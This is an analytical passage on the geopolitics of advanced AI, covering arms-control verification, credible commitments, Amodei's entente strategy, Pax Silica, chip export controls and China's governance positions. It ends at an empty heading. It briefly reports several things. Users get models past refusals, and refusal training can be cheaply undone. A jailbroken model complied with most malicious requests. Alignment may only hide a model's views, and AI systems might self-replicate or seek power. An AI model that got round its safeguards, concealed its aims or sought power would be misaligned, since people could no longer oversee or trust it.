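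Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could check compliance without inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, which made inspections necessary, and Britain refused them. Its stocks of war material were so low that the head of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and inspectors would have shown France how little a British promise of help against Germany was worth.

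During the Cold War, satellites let the superpowers limit large missiles without inspections, but mobile medium-range missiles were harder to count. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

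These cases show that the trade-off is real, but not how often it has been decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the arms races, which also had other causes. They also claim that full inspections would have prevented the Iraq war. That is true only if Washington would have accepted a clean report, and removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998.

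The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets would be worse for some AI agreements than for others, depending on what they cover. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply armed forces and the economy depend on them. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and they will see many other secrets if the technology is widespread. AI in general has military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and it is widespread in both armed forces and the economy.

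Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be easier to control than AI in general, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and no economy depends on it yet. States could also keep those data centres apart from the computers that run military AI. That separation may be hard to maintain, because the companies that train the most advanced American models also sell AI to the Pentagon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors could learn what hardware a data centre uses, where it is vulnerable and how its owners protect it. A rival that helped to design the checking equipment could also build in a way to fake compliance.

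An outside inspector trusted by both sides, technical methods that reveal little beyond compliance, and greater openness would each ease the problem. The United States pushed for inspections during the Cold War partly because its own society was already easier to observe than the Soviet one. A similar imbalance exists with China, which would reveal more by admitting inspectors than the United States would.

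### What a leading state could offer

Inspectors can check what a state is doing now, but not what it will do once it has superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive advantage. Doing so would be in the United States' own interest, because a rival that believed this would have less reason to start a preventive war.

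Rivals may doubt each other's promises for two reasons. The penalty for breaking a promise may look enormous today but trivial to a country that superintelligence has made vastly richer and stronger. A country's intentions can also change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the current ones.

In the worked example, the rising state gains 40 by breaking its promise, so it will keep the promise only if breaking it also causes losses of more than 40. Money spent in advance to show good faith does not help, because it is gone whether or not the state keeps its word, and an aggressive state would willingly spend it to buy time. Patell and Guest therefore rate such spending as a poor signal, and future costs that a state must pay in any case as no better.

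A state that broke a public pledge would lose some of its reputation, but Patell and Guest still judge pledges too weak on their own. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it, and other governments would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which public disapproval made such assurances credible, though no survey can recreate the temptation of a decisive advantage.

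Patell and Guest are more hopeful about collateral, which a state forfeits if it breaks its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. It is hard to say how much collateral would be enough, since a sum that is large today might be trivial after an AI boom. Patell and Guest suggest using historical treasures, which AI could not make more plentiful. An aggressive superpower might also take its collateral back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and its main victim at the same time.

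Changes to American institutions would demand less of the United States but would also reassure rivals less. The president could appoint people with a record of restraint, tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes, or accept a law requiring Congress's approval for a first strike. Such a law would need careful wording, because a 2014 bill covered only combat by members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and end sooner. New rules for AI-derived weapons might also convince rivals that such weapons were close.

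The strongest assurance would be to make an attack impossible. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that work only in response to aggression. Such weapons would have to make up most of the arsenal, and both sides would have a motive to fool the weapons' sensors. A missile that disables itself over a particular country would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its own location.

Punishment could also be automatic, though powerful states would still have to apply it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if one member complained, UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

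Patell and Guest think these measures would probably not fully reassure rivals who were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it to crush them. Real governments are less certain, which makes them easier to reassure. If the rising state in the example promised the declining state 60 of the later stakes, the declining state would do better to accept than to fight as long as it thought the promise was at least 67% likely to hold. If each side lost 30 instead of 10 by going to war, 33% would be enough. The promise might also need to last only until the weaker state caught up.

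A leader could instead reduce what its rivals stand to lose. Fearon notes that rising states in Europe sometimes let other states make matching gains, which gave those states less reason to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient so that being first matters less. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favors restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. In the example, a declining state whose chance of winning stayed above 56% would have no reason to attack, whatever its rival promised.

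### Rules written into AI systems

The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the UN Charter and in its 1972 communiqué with China. Patell and Guest suggest adding the same principle to model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. Even a rule that officials could easily remove would give rivals some evidence of American intentions. If changes had to be public, removing the rule would also warn rivals.

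The more ambitious version is an AI system that refuses to help destroy another state even when its own government orders it to. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought a few years of research could probably make AI systems as capable as those of the time refuse to violate international agreements, but that this might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems.

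Patell and Guest explain why such a guarantee would be hard to trust. Users already get AI systems to do things their developers forbid, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Rivals would also have to be sure that no secret system lacked the rule. A system that never worked directly on weapons could still help with research that led to one. And since AI systems help to build their successors, each generation would have to pass the rule on to the next.

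If a rule could be made permanent in an AI system, engineers would lose some of the ability they need to change the system's goals and correct its faults. The same technique could also make a dictator's orders permanent. A rule that future officials can change reassures rivals less, but it lets those officials fix mistakes.

### Binding the next government

Rivals have to think about who will hold office later, because officials could change the rules. The United States may replace its president every four years, and Powell mentions that one Congress cannot bind another as a reason bargains fail. Ratifying a treaty requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan this way, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop him.

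Congress has tried to make it harder for presidents to leave treaties. In 2019 it required 120 days' warning before the government gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. The Trump administration gave notice the following May without waiting. A 2023 law bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate, but it is uncertain whether the courts would enforce it. American institutions are better at exposing a change of policy than at preventing one. Journalists, courts and opposition parties make it hard to abandon an agreement in secret.

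Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and Vladimir Putin has dominated Russia since 2000, so either man could still be in power years after signing an agreement, but no independent court could make him keep it. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018. Russia's constitutional amendments of 2020 allowed Putin to run again and let Russia disregard rulings by international bodies that it considers contrary to its constitution. Fearon observes that a perfectly secure leader cannot make a promise believable by risking punishment at home. Both men are also in their seventies, and nobody knows who will succeed them.

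In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that the uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or unrest can also make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, accepted missile inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

### The promises each side remembers

Western governments cite the Budapest Memorandum as a reason to doubt Russia's promises. In December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, as Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its soil. The last warheads went to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Moscow has argued that the 2014 change of government in Kyiv was a coup that altered its obligations, and that it had promised only not to use nuclear weapons. The text does not support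 the second claim, since it rules out any force except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking the promise, and it left Ukraine to seek help from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

Iran, Russia and China cite the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal, which all three had joined, as a reason to doubt American promises. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump left the deal in May 2018, although UN inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. President Obama had never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could leave without a vote.

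China also cites a 1982 communiqué in which the United States said it intended to gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan. The United States replies that this depended on China seeking a peaceful settlement. American officials cite Xi's 2015 statement that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, where it later installed missiles.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to keep honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The institute's distrust of opponents is supported by the Soviet Union's record, since it ran a vast secret germ-weapons programme after joining the 1972 ban. The Iran deal does not fit the pattern, because the United States left it while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

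Physical changes can outlast the promises behind them. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles within four years. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of building a banned missile, but neither country could get the old ones back. Ukraine's experience shows the risk of going first, even though Moscow had kept control of the launch codes for the warheads on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine gave up those warheads within two years, in return for a promise that had to hold indefinitely. A state that agreed to give up compute or slow its research would be safer doing so in stages, each conditional on a matching step by its rival, so that it always had something left to withhold.

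## The Western bloc: how it would form, decide and use a lead

Trading concessions in stages suits rivals of roughly equal strength, but under the best-known Western plan for the transition, a coalition of democracies would first pull clearly ahead and then offer terms. Amodei called this an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and developed it in two essays in 2026. The American government has meanwhile assembled a coalition, but its members and aims differ from the ones he had in mind.

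### How the plan would work

In Amodei's plan, the coalition's members would first secure their own chip supply, keep chips and chip-making machines away from adversaries, and build bigger AI systems as fast as they could until they had a clear advantage, even a temporary one. They would then use AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. His carrot is a share of what AI makes possible, such as new medicines and faster growth, for countries that backed the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too preferred the bargain to facing a stronger enemy. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

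Amodei proposes this because he expects AI to determine which countries are powerful. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagines 100 million AI "geniuses" in a data centre, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on weapons research and so on. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, since AI might find its submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches.

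Even a stable balance of power, in which neither bloc could conquer the other, would not satisfy him. He argues that each government could still use AI to repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to resist with. On this view, coexistence with an autocratic China might be an intermediate stage but not the goal.

The January essay also argues for denying chips to authoritarian countries on safety grounds. Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because those countries would continue and nobody could make them stop. But denying them chips for a few years would give the democracies a buffer, which they could use to build AI more carefully. By September he was proposing to slow frontier AI development, though still by no more than the democracies' lead.

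In the June essay, the coalition looks more like an organisation. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI, speed up the approval of AI-designed drugs and refuse to use AI for repression. Democracies would join first, and other countries could follow if they met the coalition's standards.

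Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) sets out two scenarios. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls, stops Chinese labs from copying American models and promotes American AI abroad. This secures the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, so China doesn't match the American breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The lead attracts partners, who help extend it. In the other scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open. Chinese models stay only a few months behind, and Beijing gains ground by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheaper systems abroad.

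Anthropic argues that a wide lead would also make development safer, because companies in a close race feel pressure to skip tests and governments hesitate to regulate them. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for American models. Some of the race models support the argument, because in them a follower that is far behind has less to gain from taking risks. But Anthropic's two scenarios differ mainly in what Washington does, and neither has China responding to a widening gap by cutting off minerals, sabotaging data centres or threatening Taiwan.

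### What China would be offered

In 2024 Amodei offered China the same bargain as everyone else, in which it would receive all the benefits if it stopped competing with the democracies. He also expected democracies to use AI to get uncensored information past autocratic governments, so accepting the bargain would not have protected the Communist Party's hold on power. Early in 2025 he wrote, as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. He worried that if China drew level in AI, it could put more talent and money into military uses and take the lead in everything.

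Amodei's January 2026 essay is harsher. He writes that a coalition that was well ahead could "contain" autocracies, and that democracies should help their intelligence services weaken such governments from the inside. He also describes, but does not fully endorse, the view that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but sees some chance of a global agreement on biological weapons, because dictators fear bioterrorism too.

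By June the coalition was again open to every country, at least in principle. Amodei would ideally like the entire world to join, but every member would have to reject AI-powered repression. China's present government could hardly meet that condition, and his fallback is to contain and outcompete the regimes that refuse.

Anthropic describes the lead more diplomatically, as leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. It does not say what the United States would ask for or give in return. Five months earlier, Chhabra (2025) had told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that the Chinese Communist Party seeks only dominance of the most critical technologies, not coexistence with the United States. If that is right, Beijing would probably accept a deal only under severe pressure, but otherwise the West has less need of an overwhelming lead.

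A Chinese official who read all these texts would find both an offer of medicine and growth and a proposal to weaken his government from within. China would also receive the benefits only after it had given up competing, when the coalition would have the least need to keep its word.

### If nobody can control what the winner builds

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark thinks the plan would fail even if the democracies won. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. Tegmark expects this outcome because he thinks engineers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He argues that much of what companies call alignment trains models not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan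 for controlling an AGI.

Tegmark would rather have each country license AI as it licenses drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", which people can control and which helps with specific goals, once it met national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its makers could give numerical guarantees like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

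Amodei expects the lead to provide time to work on the control problem, which he does not claim anyone has solved. But using that time for extra safety work would shorten the lead. If a bloc was 18 months ahead and spent 12 of them on safety, it would be left with six, which is about what it has now, and would have given up most of the superiority that was supposed to get its adversaries to agree to terms. In Anthropic's scenario the lead grows by itself, which would ease the conflict between safety work and staying ahead, but a fast-growing lead also leaves less time to understand each new system.

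Tegmark's alternative depends on both governments reaching the same conclusion at about the same time. If Washington decided AGI was uncontrollable and stopped, but Beijing kept going, China might finish the race alone. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* suggested that the real disagreement is over whether losing control is a greater danger than permanent dictatorship. Suppose a government that considers the two equally bad estimates that racing carries a 20% chance of losing control and a 5% chance of dictatorship, while holding back carries a 5% chance of losing control and a 30% chance of dictatorship. It would race, because the combined risk would be 25% instead of 35%. If it put the chance of losing control in a race at 40%, it would hold back, so Amodei and Tegmark could disagree about racing solely because they estimate that chance differently.

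### Provoking the race

Tegmark also argues that if the West pursues the entente strategy, China will almost certainly do the same. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look to its rival like preparations for attack, so the rival arms too.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that China was already competing. China launched its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip fund years before the United States restricted chip sales. This shows that China wanted its own chip industry whatever the United States did, but not that it would have raced to build superintelligence.

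The strategy is also hard to present as defensive, because its author openly wants military superiority over the states it excludes. Anthropic has published the year by which it hopes China will be far behind, which gives Beijing a deadline for acting.

### Turning a lead into security

Amodei wrote that democracies "may be able to parlay" their superiority into a durable advantage. The most likely way to do this is through recursive self-improvement. Yet Anthropic avoids calling the competition a race because it sees the contest as continuing, with no finish line.

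If the race has no end point, the coalition would have to stay ahead indefinitely, while China acquired each new ability a year or two later, or sooner if a model leaked. If the lead did grow without limit, every nuclear-armed state outside the coalition would have a motive for preventive war. The plan works best if the lead is large enough to make China accept terms but too small to make it desperate, and nobody has shown how large that is.

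From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it could not use that lead to secure international control of atomic energy. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, it made a generous-sounding offer to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy and could punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. This is a discouraging precedent for a bloc that hopes to use a lead in AI to win agreement, though AI may give its owner more usable power than a small stock of bombs did.

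Amodei's precedent for offering AI's benefits as an incentive is Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. The programme spread the means to make weapons along with the benefits. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. AI chips are easier to put to military use than a reactor, and a coalition that shared them freely would struggle to recover them from a member that left.

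Other critics object to who would write the rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that advanced economies designed without them, and that democracies weaken their claim to legitimacy when they write rules to exclude others. Amodei's coalition would admit newcomers, but on terms its founders had already set.

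Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy, because it competes with the Chinese labs that chip controls hold back. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that its safety story strengthens its market position. This is a reason to check Anthropic's figures, but it does not make Anthropic's argument wrong.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched the existing coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed the founding declaration with the United States, according to VOA (2026). The department said the initiative would reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers and was not meant to isolate any country. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counted eleven signatory states, and India joined in February.

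Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that by the June summit the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and that 35 economies had signed a separate statement on AI opportunities. He reports complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

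On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the text, which Tulsa Today published in full, they agree on what needs protecting. One category is sensitive technology, such as materials, software and know-how that would give a hostile state a military advantage. The other is critical infrastructure, including ports, power supplies and data networks. They also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five:

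- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The declaration contains no deadlines, budget, voting rules or penalties. Its signatories call protection a "shared endeavor", a phrase that commits none of them to any specific action. They also did not agree on a name for the technology. The text uses Washington's term "super intelligence", with a footnote explaining that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

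No member of the European Union signed the group's most detailed statement on protecting the supply chain, and neither did Taiwan. The signatories therefore don't include the Netherlands, which has authority over ASML's lithography machines, or Taiwan, which has authority over TSMC's main factories.

The bloc's members all have something to contribute or to gain, such as chips, minerals, money, energy or places to build, but they are not all democracies. The word "democracy" does not appear in the declaration, and Qatar and the UAE are monarchies that ban political parties. The UAE and India also belong to BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed Kazakhstan, which has a defence treaty with Russia, as a member of the bloc in June.

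The Gulf states are attractive because they can build data centres quickly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than doubling the price of electricity would. But Carnegie recommends a coalition of democracies. Amodei fears non-democracies with large data centres because their governments could seize the computers and the AI running on them, though he considers these countries much less dangerous than China.

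Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said in a speech published by the Hudson Institute that winning the AI race means having the best technology, making American-led systems the global default and securing the supply chains. But Amodei, who compares AI to nuclear weapons, thinks spreading American technology around the world is the wrong goal.

Pax Silica also has practical problems. China does about 90% of critical-mineral processing and makes 94% of permanent magnets, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. It has suspended some export controls on rare earths and battery materials, but only until 10 January 2027. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how Washington will pay for and monitor its plans, which include a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million cargo-checking project in Panama. Maxwell's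 *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

Beijing sees the group as a bloc aimed at China and promotes its own World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain.

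### What export controls have achieved

Washington has gone further in denying China chips than in any other part of the entente strategy. It began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to China in October 2022. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Managers at leading Chinese labs name the shortage of compute as a main constraint, and one executive called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge". Their statements are good evidence because they gain nothing by admitting weakness. The longer trend is less certain, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in high-bandwidth memory to shrink by 2028.

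Export controls have held back China's chip supplies more than its models. The Institute for Progress estimates that America has a sixteenfold advantage in compute, which should be worth roughly two years if the compute behind the largest models grows fourfold a year, but Chinese models trail by only six or seven months. Anthropic blames evasion of the controls and copying. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, which was possible because the law covered chip sales but not remote rental. Published research and good engineering, which export controls cannot stop, probably explain part of the difference too.

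A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the rental loophole by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to this computing power. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, and it will work only if data-centre owners find out who their customers really are.

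American chip policy has been inconsistent. In January 2026 President Trump moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, which Amodei called "crazy" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Ten months later his administration restricted the renting of chips abroad, in a rule that took effect on the day Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. Allies that follow US restrictions have to give up sales to China without knowing whether the US will reverse them.

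### Where the allies disagree

Allies have also seen Washington cut off access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). One day earlier, Amodei had published his plan to share AI's benefits within a coalition. The suspension applied to allies as well as adversaries. A government that had built its hospitals or cyberdefences around an American model would have learned that Washington could withdraw it overnight. Helberg accuses America's opponents of using dependency "as a leash", and allies could now make the same complaint about the United States.

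The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how widely to share AI, and each holds a position that suits its own interests. In The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, OpenAI's chief executive argues for spreading American AI abroad because its values spread with it, while Anthropic prefers to keep the most powerful hardware scarce and limit the frontier to a few accountable actors.

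The split over international rules is deeper. A White House adviser said that the United States "totally" rejects global AI governance, according to a headline in New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. On 9 November 2026, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

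The Paris Call requires little of its signatories, so Washington's absence had almost no practical effect. That absence does show that Western governments are organising around different problems, with the Paris signatories seeking common safety practices and Pax Silica's members seeking secure supplies. Canada took part in Paris but is not in Pax Silica. Two leading American labs signed the Paris Call even though their government did not.

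### Who would decide

Amodei describes a coalition of states that each keep full authority over their own affairs. This arrangement would be enough for sharing test results, but not for deciding how large a lead is large enough, when to slow down, what to offer China or when to use force. None of his essays includes a procedure for making these decisions.

Western states have made such choices in several ways. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran COCOM, a committee that listed goods its members should not sell to communist countries. It had no founding treaty and worked by consensus, and each government policed its own companies. In 1987 the allies learned that firms in Japan and Norway had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. NATO also works by consensus. Its members consult each other on nuclear weapons, but the US president decides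 whether to use American ones.

An AI bloc would probably resemble NATO's nuclear arrangements more than COCOM, because the leading labs and most of the compute are American. Allies would have some influence through the steps in chip-making that they control, but they might lose it if an American superintelligence helped design substitutes. The commitment problem that divides rivals would then exist inside the bloc too. Allies that want a say in how the lead is used would have to secure it beforehand, for example by insisting that many of the chips be located on their territory and subject to their laws.

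It is not clear who would decide in Washington either. The State Department promotes American AI abroad, the Commerce Department has cut off foreigners' access to it, and private companies choose what to build. Among those Amodei fears could misuse AI to seize or wield power, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies fourth. A coalition that left every decision to the White House and a few labs would have no check on either.

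An agreement with China might not need the whole West. The United States could bind its own frontier labs by law, but a bargain on chips would need at least five governments: the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Washington could not promise China new lithography machines without a Dutch export licence, and it could not keep up the pressure on China if Japan or South Korea began to sell what Washington had banned.

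## What China, Russia and other states want and have built

In any bargain over chips, China would make demands that it has been publishing since 2023. These have changed less than American policy has over the same period. Russia shares some of them, but it has less to offer than China and more that it could threaten to do. Many other governments want both American chips and Chinese help, and are trying to avoid choosing between them.

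### Beijing's terms

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and it contained most of China's later demands. The initiative calls for AI to always stay under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it, whatever its size or social system. It also calls on AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to. A year after Washington imposed its first sweeping chip controls on China, Beijing also used the initiative to object to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development.

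In July 2025, three days after President Trump published a plan for winning the AI race, China added a work programme. The *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) describes AI as a possible "international public good" but one with unprecedented risks. Most of its 13 sections concern spreading the technology through infrastructure, shared data, open-source software and training for poorer countries. The safety section proposes testing AI systems and regulating them according to their risk.

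A June 2026 white paper covered global governance more broadly. At its launch, the planning official Zhou Haibing said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and he rejected "closed and exclusive development models" and technological monopolies (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*).

Xi gave the most authoritative statement of China's position in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He also asked other countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others, which in practice is a complaint about export controls. Beijing does not apply this principle consistently.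 In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths, though it has since suspended that rule.

Xi also said that AI should not erode countries' cultures, and he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, an AI weather-warning system for 30 of them, and cooperation centres with six regional groups. The offer is small, since the training comes to seven or eight places per country per year if spread across roughly 130 developing countries. But it has no political conditions, unlike membership of Amodei's coalition.

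### Why China is unlikely to slow down

Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability", and he did not propose a pause or a limit on what AI systems can do. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had said at Davos in January 2025 that a driver needs working brakes to press the accelerator with confidence. Both men treat safety as a way to develop AI faster. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a group that includes China, Russia and India, has adopted the same approach. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a text in which the group's leaders commit to "a balance between development and security" in international regulation.

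China also has reason to refuse because it is behind in the race, and a freeze on compute at today's levels would preserve America's large advantage. Amodei's idea that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead would appeal to Beijing little more, because chip controls would stay in place during the slowdown. China would probably find it easier to accept a ceiling on the capability of the strongest models, since it would bind American labs first and Chinese labs could keep improving until they reached it. Beijing would still have to believe that Washington was not secretly keeping a stronger system.

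China also seems less focused on superintelligence than on using the AI it already has. In August 2025 the government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% of their intended uses by 2027. China's companies are more ambitious. A month later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as the starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. If Chinese leaders share the government's priorities rather than Wu's, they would give up little today by promising not to build superintelligence. But they would also see little reason to let in foreign inspectors to check for something they consider remote.

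### What Chinese leaders mean by control

Xi ended his Shanghai speech by calling for measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's collection of specialists' comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, identifies this as his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. In January he had warned about losing control of future technologies in general.

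Arcesati thinks he may not have meant what Western safety researchers mean. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", a word that can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Communist Party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to define human control broadly, as the preservation of human judgement and power. A government could lose that kind of control if officials came to rely on AI for their decisions, even if no machine disobeyed them.

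In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, sees a meaningful shift in how Chinese leaders talk about AI safety, which they used to mention at the end of a speech, if at all. She thinks they gave it more prominence as Chinese models approached the frontier, partly because foreign customers and governments care about it. She leaves open whether this is conviction or salesmanship, and points out that China still places only modest requirements on developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems that applications are built on.

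Some Chinese scientists are as worried as their Western colleagues. In March 2024 the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western researchers in signing a statement in Beijing. One of its red lines was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Six months later a Chinese standards committee issued a safety framework that mentioned the possibility of AI seeking power and trying to take control from humans. Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks that large language models are the wrong route to general intelligence.

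The concern exists among China's scientific elite and in some official texts, but it has not yet led to any known limit on how capable a Chinese model may be. If Beijing delayed a Chinese model for safety reasons, that would be better evidence of its concern than another speech. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina collection, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Such rules would also affect China's promise of open technology. Schaefer notes that powerful open models are dangerous to release and that their rising cost gives companies a reason to charge for access.

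### The World AI Cooperation Organization

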